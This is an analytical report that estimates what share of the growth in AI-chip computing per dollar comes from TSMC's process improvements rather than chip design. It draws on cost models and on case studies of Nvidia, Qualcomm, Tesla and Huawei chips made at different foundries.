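Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell chips is close to a natural experiment, because performance per dollar rose a lot while the manufacturing process hardly changed. IFP, a US think tank, confirms that both generations use TSMC's 4nm technology, in versions Nvidia calls 4N for Hopper and 4NP for Blackwell.

Epoch AI adjusts each chip's speed for the number format it uses. On that basis, at the end of 2025 the GB200, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells with its own central processor, had 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the later GB300 had 2.33 times.

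Most of the GB200's gain came from using more silicon. An Nvidia chart published by the National Academies lists peak speeds of 4,000 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 20,000 trillion for the B200, the Blackwell chip in the GB200. The H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers. Halving the B200 figure to adjust for this leaves a 2.5-fold gain. But the B200 has two large logic dies and the H100 has one, so the gain per die is 1.25-fold.

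| | GB200 relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| Speed, adjusted for number format | 2.5 |
| Silicon area of the logic dies | 2 |
| Speed per unit of area | 1.25 |
| Price (implied by the other figures) | 1.42 |
| Silicon area per dollar | 1.41 |
| Speed per dollar | 1.76 |

On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the gain in computing per dollar came from more silicon per dollar, and 40% from more speed per unit of area.

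Doubling the silicon made computing cheaper because Nvidia raised the price by only 42%, to about $37,000. Nvidia could afford this because a second logic die costs a few hundred dollars to make. If it had doubled the price too, performance per dollar would have risen only 1.25-fold.

4NP is a refinement of 4N, so some of the gain per unit of area probably came from the process. The process share for this generation would be 40% if all of that gain came from the process and zero if none did.

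The GB300 is a less useful comparison. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the B300, from the same generation, is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, rather than the usual two. Epoch AI's figure of 2.33 appears to use the 4-bit speed, since Epoch AI reports a roughly 200-fold gain in speed over the 2016 P100 and the 8-bit speed would give only about 100-fold. At 8 bits, the GB300 provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the H100.

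The previous generation shows how much these comparisons depend on pricing. Between the A100 and the H100, Nvidia moved from TSMC's 7nm process to 4N, a full step forward, and peak speed rose 3.2-fold. But the H100 cost about two and a half times as much, so in early 2023 its performance per dollar was 1.27 times the A100's. The generation with a new process therefore brought the smaller gain per dollar of the two. Over one or two generations, price-performance reflects Nvidia's pricing at least as much as TSMC's progress, so working out the process's share of the gain requires longer trends or direct estimates of what a better process does.

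### What a more expensive or slower die does to the price

The logic die is a small part of the cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives every row of this breakdown except the last, which is the remainder.

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
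| Dies and memory lost in faulty packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

Epoch AI's cost model assumes that a 4NP wafer costs $17,000, has room for 65 dies, and yields about 60% working dies, so each good die costs about $440. The cost of faulty packages is much less certain, at $420 to $1,700. Across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI found that logic dies stayed at 13–14% of component spending in 2024 and 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%.

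When a package fails, Nvidia loses the dies inside it, so a more expensive die makes each failure more expensive. Including those losses, logic accounts for about $1,140 of the $6,400, or 18%, which is close to the one fifth assumed in earlier chapters.

A B200 sells for $30,000–40,000, which gives Nvidia a gross margin of around 80% on the chip. Nvidia's margin across all products is lower, about 73%, partly because it sells many chips inside servers that also contain less profitable parts. The next table assumes a price of $35,000 and compares a die that costs twice as much with a chip that runs a third slower. A buyer needs 1.5 times as many of the slower chips to do the same work.

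| | Production cost | Price if Nvidia adds only the extra cost | Price if Nvidia keeps its percentage margin | Years lost at 49% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 today | $6,400 | $35,000 | $35,000 | – |
| Logic dies cost twice as much | $7,500 (+18%) | $36,100 (+3%) | $41,200 (+18%) | 0.1–0.4 |
| Chip is a third slower, for the same work | $9,600 (+50%) | $52,500 (+50%) | $52,500 (+50%) | 1.0 |

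A slower chip therefore reduces computing per dollar far more than an expensive die does. The last row assumes that Nvidia would charge the same for the slower chip. With a margin of 80%, it could cut the price and still make a profit, but it would have little reason to if every competitor had lost the same process.

The designer could also make up for lost speed by adding a third die. The die would cost about $570, including losses, and a larger package would add perhaps $550. Production cost would rise by about 18% and the price by as little as 3%, as long as the package had room for the die, the memory could supply it with data, and the owner could power and cool it.

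Transistors would not become more expensive on an older process. Bajarin's *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 on TSMC's 5nm process and will cost about $11 on A16, the process after 2nm. The figures come from a private model and depend on uncertain yields, but Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising. *Defying Moore*, an article in the Communications of the ACM, estimates that the cost per transistor fell by almost 40% from 12nm to 7nm but by only 4% from 5nm to 3nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* puts the end of the decline much earlier, at 28nm. None of these estimates shows a transistor on the newest processes costing much less than one at 5nm. Designers would instead lose the ability to fit more transistors into the same area and run them on less power.

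### Where past gains came from

The best-known breakdown of progress in AI chips comes from *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, at the Hot Chips conference. Dally explained how the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip rose a thousandfold in ten years, from the K20X to the H100.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
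|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Better processes, from 28nm to 5nm | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2 | 10% |

Complex instructions would save energy on any process, because each one does more arithmetic for the same overhead. In Dally's later chart, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, however much arithmetic the instruction does. A simple multiply-and-add on 16-bit numbers needs only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so nearly all the energy goes into overhead. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

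The 13% measures speed per chip, without regard to price, and includes the full gain from shorter number formats. Dally's factor for the process, a 2.5-fold gain in ten years, is more useful than the percentage. It equals 9.6% a year. In the later chart, which extends to the B200, better processes account for a threefold gain in twelve years, which is also 9.6% a year. On a logarithmic scale, this rate is 23% of the recent growth in price-performance, or 33% of the slower trend, in which price-performance doubles every 2.5 years.

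Nvidia has an interest in crediting its own engineers, and its *Heeding Huang’s Law* presents the thousandfold gain as an achievement that Dally's research team of more than 300 people helped deliver. But the chips' speeds support Dally's general point. Peak speed rose almost sixfold between the P100 and the V100, released a year later, while the process changed only from 16nm to 12nm. The V100 was the first Nvidia chip with circuits made specifically for multiplying blocks of numbers.

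Those circuits still need transistors, and a better process fits more of them in the same space. According to *Defying Moore*, a circuit at 5nm takes up only about a fifth of the area it did at 16nm. Dally's 2.5-fold gain from process is too small to include all of that roughly fivefold increase in density, so his breakdown probably counts some of the gain from better processes under complex instructions.

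In 2019 the computer scientists Fuchs and Wentzlaff made a broader version of this argument. According to *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020), they attributed much of the benefit of specialised chips to better use of a given number of transistors. A 5nm chip might hold 100 billion transistors, but heat would prevent it from using them all at once. Once the number of useful transistors stopped growing, specialised designs would soon hit an "accelerator wall" and stop improving. Blackwell's gains on nearly the same process are evidence against a wall right at 5nm. But its speed per unit of area rose by only a quarter, and the rest of the gain per chip came from a second die. That is roughly what one would expect if design alone were yielding smaller gains.

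Studies of general-purpose graphics chips from the same period give the process a larger role. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) used data on more than 4,000 processors and ranked higher clock frequency as the most important cause of faster GPUs. Larger dies and higher power also contributed. Better processes helped make the higher frequencies possible.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, allows a rough calculation. Its researchers fitted this equation to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

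log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 · log₁₀(number of cores) − 0.40 · log₁₀(process size)

The number of cores grew 29% a year, and the process size, in nominal nanometres, shrank 14% a year. Multiplying each trend by its coefficient attributes 20% of the gain to the process. But this attributes every additional core to design, though most of them fitted on the chip only because transistors had shrunk. Transistors per GPU doubled every 2.7 years, as did cores, while average die size took about ten years to double. Smaller transistors thus provided almost three quarters of the room for new cores. Attributing that room to the process raises its share to nearly 80%.

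The true share for those GPUs was somewhere in between, and the range is wide because cores and process size improved together. Epoch AI's researchers warn against reading their coefficients as causes. Their equation also leaves out shorter number formats and the circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, which together produced most of the gains in Dally's breakdown, so the 80% describes an older kind of progress that didn't rely on them.

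In newer work, Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, the kind of chip AI companies use. Among the fastest chips of each year, speed with 16-bit numbers grew 69% a year and launch prices grew 23% a year, which implies that speed per dollar grew about 37% a year. The researchers left out formats with fewer bits because gains from cutting bits can't continue for long. Dally's 9.6% a year from better processes would be 29% of this trend.

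FLOP/s per dollar can overstate the gain for AI tasks. In the same data, memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, improved by less than 6% a year per dollar. Many AI tasks spend part of their time waiting for memory, and a better logic process does little to shorten the wait.

*Defying Moore* estimates what a better process does for such tasks. Its model divides a task's running time into three fractions: r_c for arithmetic, r_b for moving data to and from memory, and r_l for small operations that mostly wait. The speed-up is then:

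speed-up = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_b/s_b + r_l/s_l)

Each s is the factor by which the new process speeds up that part. Going from 12nm to 3nm, on a die of the same size, makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and the small operations roughly 2.6 times as fast, while memory bandwidth doesn't change. For a language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on memory and 10% on small operations, the overall speedup is 1/(0.044 + 0.26 + 0.038), or 2.9. From 7nm to 3nm, the calculated speedup is only 1.45.

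The model predicted that the A100 would run BERT, an early language model, 2.3 times as fast as the V100, and the measured gain was 2.1. Its predictions were also somewhat too high on most other tasks. Nvidia went from 12nm in the V100 of 2017 to 3nm in the Rubin series of 2026, so the 2.9-fold gain took nine years, or 13% a year. The 1.45-fold gain from the A100's 7nm to 3nm took six years, or 6% a year. These rates are 30% and 16% of recent annual growth in price-performance. Both shares are probably slightly too low, because they compare gains on real tasks with growth in peak speed, which has been faster.

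### Designs that need the better process

If designers could always make up for an older process with more silicon, even a quarter would be too high. *Defying Moore* estimates that a design moved from 3nm back to 5nm takes up 1.6 times the area and that its circuits take 13% longer for each step. The same work therefore takes about 1.8 times the silicon, but a 5nm wafer costs a fifth less, so the logic costs only 1.4 times as much. For a chip with a B200's costs, that adds about $500, or 1% to 2% of the price.

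If the designer can't add silicon, the chip is slower by a factor of 1.8, a loss that takes 1.4 years to recover at the recent growth rate. TSMC introduced 3nm 2.7 years after 5nm, so in this case the process accounts for 53% of the gain. This is an upper limit for the step from 5nm to 3nm, because the memory cells on an AI die shrink less than the logic.

Power and packaging limit how much silicon a designer can add. Nvidia's dies are already near the largest size a lithography machine can print, so adding silicon means putting more dies in a larger package. More dies also produce more heat. Del Sozzo and colleagues record that the power draw of Nvidia's top chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, which has required more cooling.

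Over several generations the limits become severe. By *Defying Moore*'s figures, putting Blackwell's circuits on a 16nm process would take about ten dies of the largest possible size instead of two, and the chip would draw roughly three times the power and run at less than half the speed. Nobody could have sold that chip in 2016, so to that extent Blackwell's design gains depended on about six years of process improvements.

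A gap of two to three years is much smaller. TSMC says N2 can run 15% faster than 3nm, according to SemiAnalysis. With 15% higher density, that gives 1.32 times the performance per unit of area. N2 came three years after 3nm, so the gain is about 10% a year, almost the same as in Dally's breakdown. If power is the limit, using 30% less of it allows 1.43 times as many operations per watt, a gain of 13% a year. At the recent growth rate, the process accounts for 23% of the total gain if measured by area and 30% if measured by power.

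*Defying Moore* also argues that better design can replace a better process, and describes a 12nm chip, Galileo, that could outperform the A100 and H100 on AI tasks. Galileo is only a modelled design, and it leaves out functions that Nvidia's GPUs keep for scientific computing and graphics. If designers can get such large gains from specialisation at 12nm, they can get them at 3nm as well. Galileo is therefore better evidence that AI could progress without new processes than that losing an existing one wouldn't reduce computing per dollar.

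### The cost of running chips on an older process

Price-performance counts only the purchase price, but chips made on an older process also use more electricity for the same work. xAI's Colossus, the fastest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At an assumed seven cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity would cost $550 million, or 8% of the hardware's price. Buildings, cooling and power supply would add another $600 million over the same three years if they cost $10 million per megawatt and last fifteen years.

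3nm chips would need 43% more power than N2 chips for the same work, which would raise the total cost by about 6%. At the recent growth rate of computing per dollar, making that up takes less than two months. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* implies an even lower share for electricity. It lists an eight-chip H200 server at about $450,000 with a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts. Three years of electricity for that server would cost $19,000, or 4% of its price, before cooling.

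Chip efficiency matters more where a site can't get more power. A data centre with a fixed supply would do 30% less computing with the less efficient chips, however many its owner could afford. The performance per watt of AI supercomputers has risen 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, making up the loss would take about 15 months.

An older cost model, from Khan and Mann's CSET report *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), made running costs look far more important. It used a hypothetical 5nm GPU with 90.7 billion transistors and the same die size as the P100, 610 square millimetres. According to Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), Khan and Mann estimated that a $17,000 wafer would provide 71.4 of these dies, at $238 each. Design added $108 per chip, and packaging and testing added $80, for a total of $426.

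Khan and Mann calculated the cost of the same number of transistors on each older process. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reports that a 7nm wafer cost only about $9,300, but the same circuits took up more of it, so the silicon for one chip came to $233. Khan and Mann then added the cost of the electricity each chip would use. The last column compares the cost of production and three years of electricity with the total for 5nm.

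| Process | Production cost | Electricity for three years | Total relative to 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm | $426 | $582 | 1.0 |
| 7nm | $421 | $726 | 1.1 |
| 16/12nm | $577 | $1,866 | 2.4 |
| 28nm | $740 | $6,960 | 7.6 |
| 90nm | $3,877 | $29,001 | 33 |

The total loss from going back one generation is 14%. The very large ratios apply only to processes that were already old in 2020, but they have since circulated without that detail. Buteau, in *Compute Is Not a Commodity*, summarises a 2026 paper that cites a 33-fold advantage for "leading-node" over "trailing-node" chips, and sensibly warns against treating the number as a constant. In Khan and Mann's model, the 33-fold figure compares 5nm with 90nm, a process from about 2004.

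The wafer prices are also too low at 90nm and too high at 5nm, according to Jones (2020) in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*. One reason is that the model applies TSMC's average profit margin to every process, although TSMC's margins are lower on new processes and higher on old ones whose equipment it has already paid off. The criticism is sound, though Jones sells a competing model. If a 5nm wafer cost a quarter less, the loss from going back to 7nm would rise from 14% to about 21%.

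The model leaves out expensive memory and the designer's profit, which is its largest limitation for today's AI chips. In the model, three years of electricity cost more than making the 5nm chip. But a real B200 sells for about eighty times the production cost in the model, so electricity is a much smaller part of what its owner pays. The model better fits a government that makes its own chips and gets them at cost.

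### The claim that older processes multiply training costs by 10 to 20

Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading AI model on older processes could cost up to 20 times as much, but they give no source. The figure resembles a claim in CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* that state-of-the-art chips are at least 10 times as cost-effective as older ones over three years. *Why AI Chips Matter* accompanied a report by Khan and Mann, whom Yadav and Reason cite elsewhere.

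But CSET counted everything at 16nm or below as state of the art, so SMIC's 7nm process, which Yadav and Reason discuss, would qualify. In Khan and Mann's model, going from 5nm back to 7nm raises lifetime cost by 14%, and even going back to 28nm raises it less than tenfold. *Defying Moore* puts the gap between 7nm and 3nm at 1.45 times for language models on a die of the same size.

SMIC's chips might still cost several times as much to train on, because of low yields, weaker designs, slower memory or poor software. Those problems are specific to a company under export controls, so the factor of 10 to 20 isn't evidence that the process accounts for a larger share of the gain.

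### A range for the process share

The table lists the estimates that give a yearly gain from better processes. It shows each gain as a share of the recent growth in price-performance and as a share of the older, slower growth.

| Evidence | Yearly gain from the process | Share of 49% growth | Share of the older trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defying Moore*, 7nm to 3nm, language models | 6% | 16% | 22% |
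| Dally, 28nm to 4nm | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| TSMC's N2 over 3nm, speed and density | 10% | 23% | 34% |
| *Defying Moore*, 12nm to 3nm, language models | 13% | 30% | 43% |
| TSMC's N2 over 3nm, power | 13% | 30% | 43% |
| *Defying Moore*, 5nm to 3nm, same area and no added silicon | 24% | 53% | 77% |

The rows are not independent, since most of them draw on foundries' own claims or on one set of scaling estimates. The last row is too high for a real AI chip, which contains a lot of memory and can spread its circuits over more dies. The first is probably too low, because it leaves out the process's role in allowing designs that would not have fit on an older one. Hopper and Blackwell are consistent with a share anywhere from zero to 40%.

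A quarter to a half is a reasonable range for the process's share of the gain in computing per dollar, and one third is still the best single figure. The share is in the upper half of that range if power or packaging limits prevent designers from adding silicon, which is more likely at foundries that have never built packages as large as TSMC's. Using a process two to three years behind would set price-performance back six to nine months if the share is one quarter, or twelve to eighteen months if it is one half, not counting any loss from lower yields.

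## What happened when AI chips were made on a lesser process

Chip designers have sometimes used a worse process than the best one on sale, either to save money or because sanctions forced them to. Their results help check the estimate that a process two to three years behind would set price-performance back six to eighteen months. A phone chip gives the cleanest comparison. Huawei's AI chips are the best-known case, but they also have weaker memory and software than Nvidia's, which makes the effect of the process harder to isolate.

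### One phone chip at two foundries

In December 2021 Qualcomm launched the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a phone processor made on Samsung's 4nm process. Five months later it announced the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, which was essentially the same chip made on TSMC's 4nm process. *Qualcomm Announces Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1* (Smith, 2022) lists the same processor cores, memory interface and features for both versions, so most of the difference between them should come from the foundry.

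Qualcomm used the better process to raise clock speeds by 7% for the main core, 10% for the graphics unit and about 12% for the other cores. It said the new chip also needed 15% less power in ordinary use.

The gap is wider if both chips run at the same speed. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 plus Gen 1 Product Brief* claims 30% better power efficiency for the processor cores, or 1.3 times as much work per watt. TechInsights' *Dimensity 9000 now available in Plus Size* reports the claim as up to 30% less power, which would mean up to 1.43 times as much work per watt. A designer moving the other way, from TSMC to Samsung, would therefore have lost a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 in performance per watt, or a factor of about 1.1 in speed.

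These figures come from Qualcomm, which was selling the new chip. Phone tests support the direction of the change but suggest that Samsung's process was not the only problem. Android Authority found that the Samsung-made version had heat problems and often scored close to the previous year's chip. But the TSMC-made version also ran hot. In one phone's fastest mode it reached 50°C, compared with 37°C in normal mode, and Android Authority calculated that it used almost twice the power. Some of the heat probably came from Qualcomm's design and the clock speeds it chose.

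TSMC has recently improved work per watt by about 13% a year, so a gap of 1.3 to 1.4 times equals two to three years of its progress, which is close to Samsung's present lag. But Samsung's 4nm process was disappointing even by Samsung's standards, so a better generation might have shown a smaller gap.

The first phones with the TSMC version were due in the third quarter of 2022, less than a year after the Samsung version's launch. That is much faster than the one to three years AI designers might need to move. But Qualcomm had already used TSMC for earlier chips and probably began the new layout before the Samsung version went on sale.

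### Why Nvidia accepted Samsung's process in 2020

Nvidia split its Ampere GPUs between two foundries. TSMC made the A100 data-centre chip on its 7nm process. Samsung made the RTX 30 gaming GPUs on 8N, a version of its 8nm process customised for Nvidia, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia confirms Samsung 8nm process* reported.

Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's Ampere & Process Technology* (2021) compares these chips with AMD's, which TSMC made on the 7nm process.

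| Chip | Use | Process | Die area (mm²) | Transistors (billion) | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Data centre | TSMC 7nm | 826 | 54.2 | 65.6 |
| AMD MI100 | Data centre | TSMC 7nm | 750 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| AMD Navi 21 | Gaming | TSMC 7nm | 520 | 26.8 | 51.5 |
| AMD Navi 10 | Gaming | TSMC 7nm | 251 | 10.3 | 41.0 |
| Nvidia GA102 | Gaming | Samsung 8nm | 628 | 28.3 | 45.1 |

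The A100 has 1.45 times the transistor density of the GA102, the largest of the gaming GPUs. Most of that difference is due to what the chips are for. Data-centre GPUs run at lower clock speeds, which lets designers pack the transistors more tightly. AMD's data-centre and gaming chips differ by almost as much, even though they are made on the same process. Among gaming GPUs, AMD's Navi 21 is only 1.14 times as dense as the GA102, and the older Navi 10 is less dense than the GA102.

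Power is harder to compare because the cards used different memory. Nvidia's top gaming cards drew up to 350 watts, while AMD's drew about 300, but Nvidia's used GDDR6X, a power-hungry type of memory. The RTX 3070 Ti, which differs little from the RTX 3070 except in using that memory, has a power rating 70 watts higher, so the memory could account for the whole gap between Nvidia and AMD. Chips and Cheese also cites two phone processors with nearly identical graphics units. The one made on Samsung's 8nm process did more work per watt than the one made on TSMC's 7nm. Different companies designed the two processors, but the result still makes a large efficiency gap between the processes less likely.

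Nvidia probably chose Samsung to save money. HWCooling's *Ampere deep dive* argues that each die cost much less at Samsung even though it was larger, and that Samsung was competing hard for customers. At Navi 21's density, the GA102 would have covered 550 square millimetres instead of 628. Samsung's version thus needed 14% more silicon, which a wafer price 12% below TSMC's would have offset.

Neither company published what Nvidia paid. An unconfirmed and perhaps optimistic estimate at the time put Samsung's price at $5,600 a wafer, while Khan and Mann's cost model put a TSMC 7nm wafer at about $9,300. At those prices, and before any difference in yield, the silicon for each GPU would have cost about 30% less at Samsung, and the step down would have lowered the cost per transistor. But Samsung offered low prices to win business from TSMC, and it would have no reason to do so if TSMC's Taiwanese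 fabs were gone.

The A100 would have been harder to move because, at 826 square millimetres, it was already close to the 858 maximum that TSMC's machines could print. A 14% increase in area would have brought it to about 940, so Nvidia would have had to remove nearly a tenth of the circuits or split the chip in two.

We can't tell from retail prices how much the process mattered. The RTX 3080, a gaming chip made on the worse process, cost $699 at launch. An A100 cost more than ten times as much but wasn't ten times as fast. The RTX 3080 therefore offered far more computing per dollar, mainly because gamers wouldn't pay data-centre prices.

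In a still older case, with the same designer and foundry, Nvidia moved its GT200 GPU from TSMC's 65nm process to 55nm in 2009. The die shrank by almost a fifth, but performance rose by only 5% and power efficiency by 10%. Chips and Cheese attributes these small gains partly to Nvidia not having designed the chip for the newer process. A designer forced to use a worse process would have a similar problem, since a layout made for a better one won't suit it.

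### Tesla's AI5 at Samsung and TSMC

Tesla is having both Samsung and TSMC make its AI5 chip for cars and robots, Samsung on its 2nm process and TSMC on its 3nm process. DQIndia's *Musk signals Tesla AI5 mass production delay to 2027* reports Elon Musk as saying that the two versions will differ slightly because each foundry translates a design into hardware differently, but that the same AI software should run identically on both.

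Neither the Samsung nor the TSMC version of Tesla's AI5 chip is in high-volume production, so there are no measurements of speed, power or cost to compare. Jin (2026) expects the two versions to differ in production cost and performance (*Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*). Once owners can test both, AI5 will be the best evidence available on how Samsung's 2nm process compares with TSMC's 3nm process for AI work.

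Tesla paired Samsung's newest process with TSMC's previous generation, which fits the estimate that Samsung's 2nm is close to TSMC's improved 3nm versions. If the two chips perform alike, a designer who lost access to TSMC's 3nm today would lose little except yield by moving to Samsung.

Shilov (2026) reports in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* that Tesla's Samsung version reached tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the fab, several months after the TSMC version. Jin puts the gap at about three months. A company that prepares for both foundries from the start, which most AI chip designers haven't done, might therefore lose months rather than years if one of them disappeared.

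Musk has also claimed that AI5 could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products at about 10% of the cost (Lee, 2026, *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips*). The claim covers Tesla's own cars and robots, and it compares a specialised chip with more general ones. Both foundries will make AI5, so the claim doesn't help in judging them.

Other AI chips made at Samsung can't yet be compared with TSMC versions. Groq's LP30 has no TSMC version, and TechSpot reports only a rumour that AMD will use Samsung's second-generation 2nm process for future server processors.

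### Huawei after TSMC

Huawei's first Ascend 910, from 2019, used TSMC's 7nm process and performed about 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 350 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress*. After US sanctions cut it off from TSMC's leading-edge fabs, Huawei turned to SMIC, whose older lithography machines have to print fine patterns in several passes.

The performance of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, is weak evidence of what SMIC can do. The chip joins two large dies and reaches 780 trillion operations per second, but Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, puts the number of Ascend dies that TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 at nearly three million, enough for almost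 1.5 million chips.

The Ascend 950 of 2026 is a better test, because Epoch AI expects it to depend far more on SMIC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC 3nm process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei also shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because SMIC's yields on large dies are poor.

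As a result, the new chip, the 950, does 36% less computing than the old 910C, adjusted for the length of the numbers. Reuters' sources described a small improvement in raw computing power (*Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026), but they may have been counting operations without that adjustment, since the 950 can work with shorter numbers. Per square millimetre of silicon, the 950 is about 7% faster than the 910C, so the loss comes from its smaller dies.

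The next table compares Nvidia's B300 with the 950DT, the version with more and faster memory. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI. The B300's 8-bit speed is its 4-bit speed divided by roughly three, and its die area is the figure for the Blackwell generation.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second (trillion) | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75 |
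| 8-bit operations per second (trillion) | 1,000 | about 4,500 | 4.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Area of the logic dies (mm²) | about 800 | about 1,600 | 2 |
| Price | about $20,000 (assumed) | about $40,000 | – |
| 4-bit speed per dollar | | | 3.4 |
| 8-bit speed per dollar | | | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | | | 1 |

At $20,000, the 950DT would offer about two thirds of an H100's performance per dollar. The A100 offered almost exactly the same performance per dollar in 2023, according to Epoch AI's price data. The A100, released in 2020, was the last Nvidia AI chip made on a 7nm process.

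Huawei's price is the least reliable number in the comparison. Reuters' sources expected the version with high-bandwidth memory to sell for about 70,000 yuan, or roughly $9,700. At that price, Nvidia would offer only 1.6 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar and 1.1 times as much 8-bit speed. The Information reported that bulk orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent raised the price of the other version, the 950PR, by 20% within weeks.

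Profit margins distort the comparison in the other direction. If Huawei accepts a much lower margin than Nvidia, the gap in production cost for the same computing power is larger than the gap in price.

High-bandwidth memory has limited Huawei at least as much as its logic process has. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers could supply enough of it for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei would produce in 2026. Huawei's 950PR chip uses slower memory instead and has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. A chip designer that moved production to Samsung or Intel could still buy high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and the United States.

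Huawei's software also wastes more of the hardware's speed. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's, but DeepSeek researchers found that it performs only about 60% as well. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Nvidia would keep its own software if it changed foundries.

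One recent result points the other way, though it doesn't measure the gap between the processes. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens (pieces of text) per second on each 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). But the models were different, and a model designed around the Ascend's limits can be much cheaper to run than one that isn't. Producing text also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, on which the two chips may be equal per dollar, so peak speed can exaggerate a hardware gap.

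Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia links 72 B200s in one rack. Each 910C has about a third of a B200's 16-bit speed, according to Tom's Hardware, so 384 of them equal about 128 B200s, which makes CloudMatrix roughly 1.8 times as fast as Nvidia's rack. SemiAnalysis credits Huawei's engineering of the whole system, including the networking and optical links, more than the chip itself.

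It also draws nearly four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware, so it uses about 2.2 times as much energy for the same work. Some of that energy goes to the optical links rather than the chips. Since at least some of the chips contained TSMC dies, the figure reflects TSMC's old 7nm process more than SMIC's.

Cheap electricity reduces the cost of the extra power use. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. In the earlier example of a US supercomputer, three years of electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour cost 8% as much as the hardware. At the Chinese price, using 2.2 times as much electricity would raise that share to about 14%.

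Huawei's newest system, due at the end of 2026, connects 8,192 chips, too many to give every pair a fast connection. Traffic between distant chips passes through shared parts of the network, so performance depends on how well the software confines heavy traffic to nearby chips. As a result, using more chips can make up for not having better ones only on some tasks.

### Which cases resemble a fall to Samsung or Intel

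The table converts each gap into years, using annual growth of 49% for performance per dollar and 34% for performance per watt. For density and clock speed, the conversion assumes that performance per dollar falls by the same factor and the chip's price stays the same.

| Comparison | Measure | Factor lost | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's gaming GPU at Samsung and AMD's at TSMC, 2020 | Transistor density | 1.14 | 0.3 |
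| Snapdragon at Samsung and at TSMC, 2022 | Clock speed | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Snapdragon at Samsung and at TSMC, 2022 | Performance per watt | 1.3–1.4 | 0.9–1.2 |
| SMIC's best process and TSMC's 3nm, 2026 | Transistor density | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Ascend 950DT and B300, 2026 | 4-bit speed per dollar | 1.6–3.4 | 1.2–3.1 |
| CloudMatrix and Nvidia's GB200 rack, 2025 | Performance per watt | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Qualcomm's switch is the closest comparison to falling back on Samsung, because the designer, design and software stayed the same. AI chips already run at the limits of power and cooling, so the loss in performance per watt matters more for them than the loss in clock speed. If an AI chip with the same power budget and price were 1.3 to 1.4 times slower, price-performance would fall back eight to eleven months. This is within the range of six to eighteen months estimated from the process share, which is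 based on a different kind of evidence.

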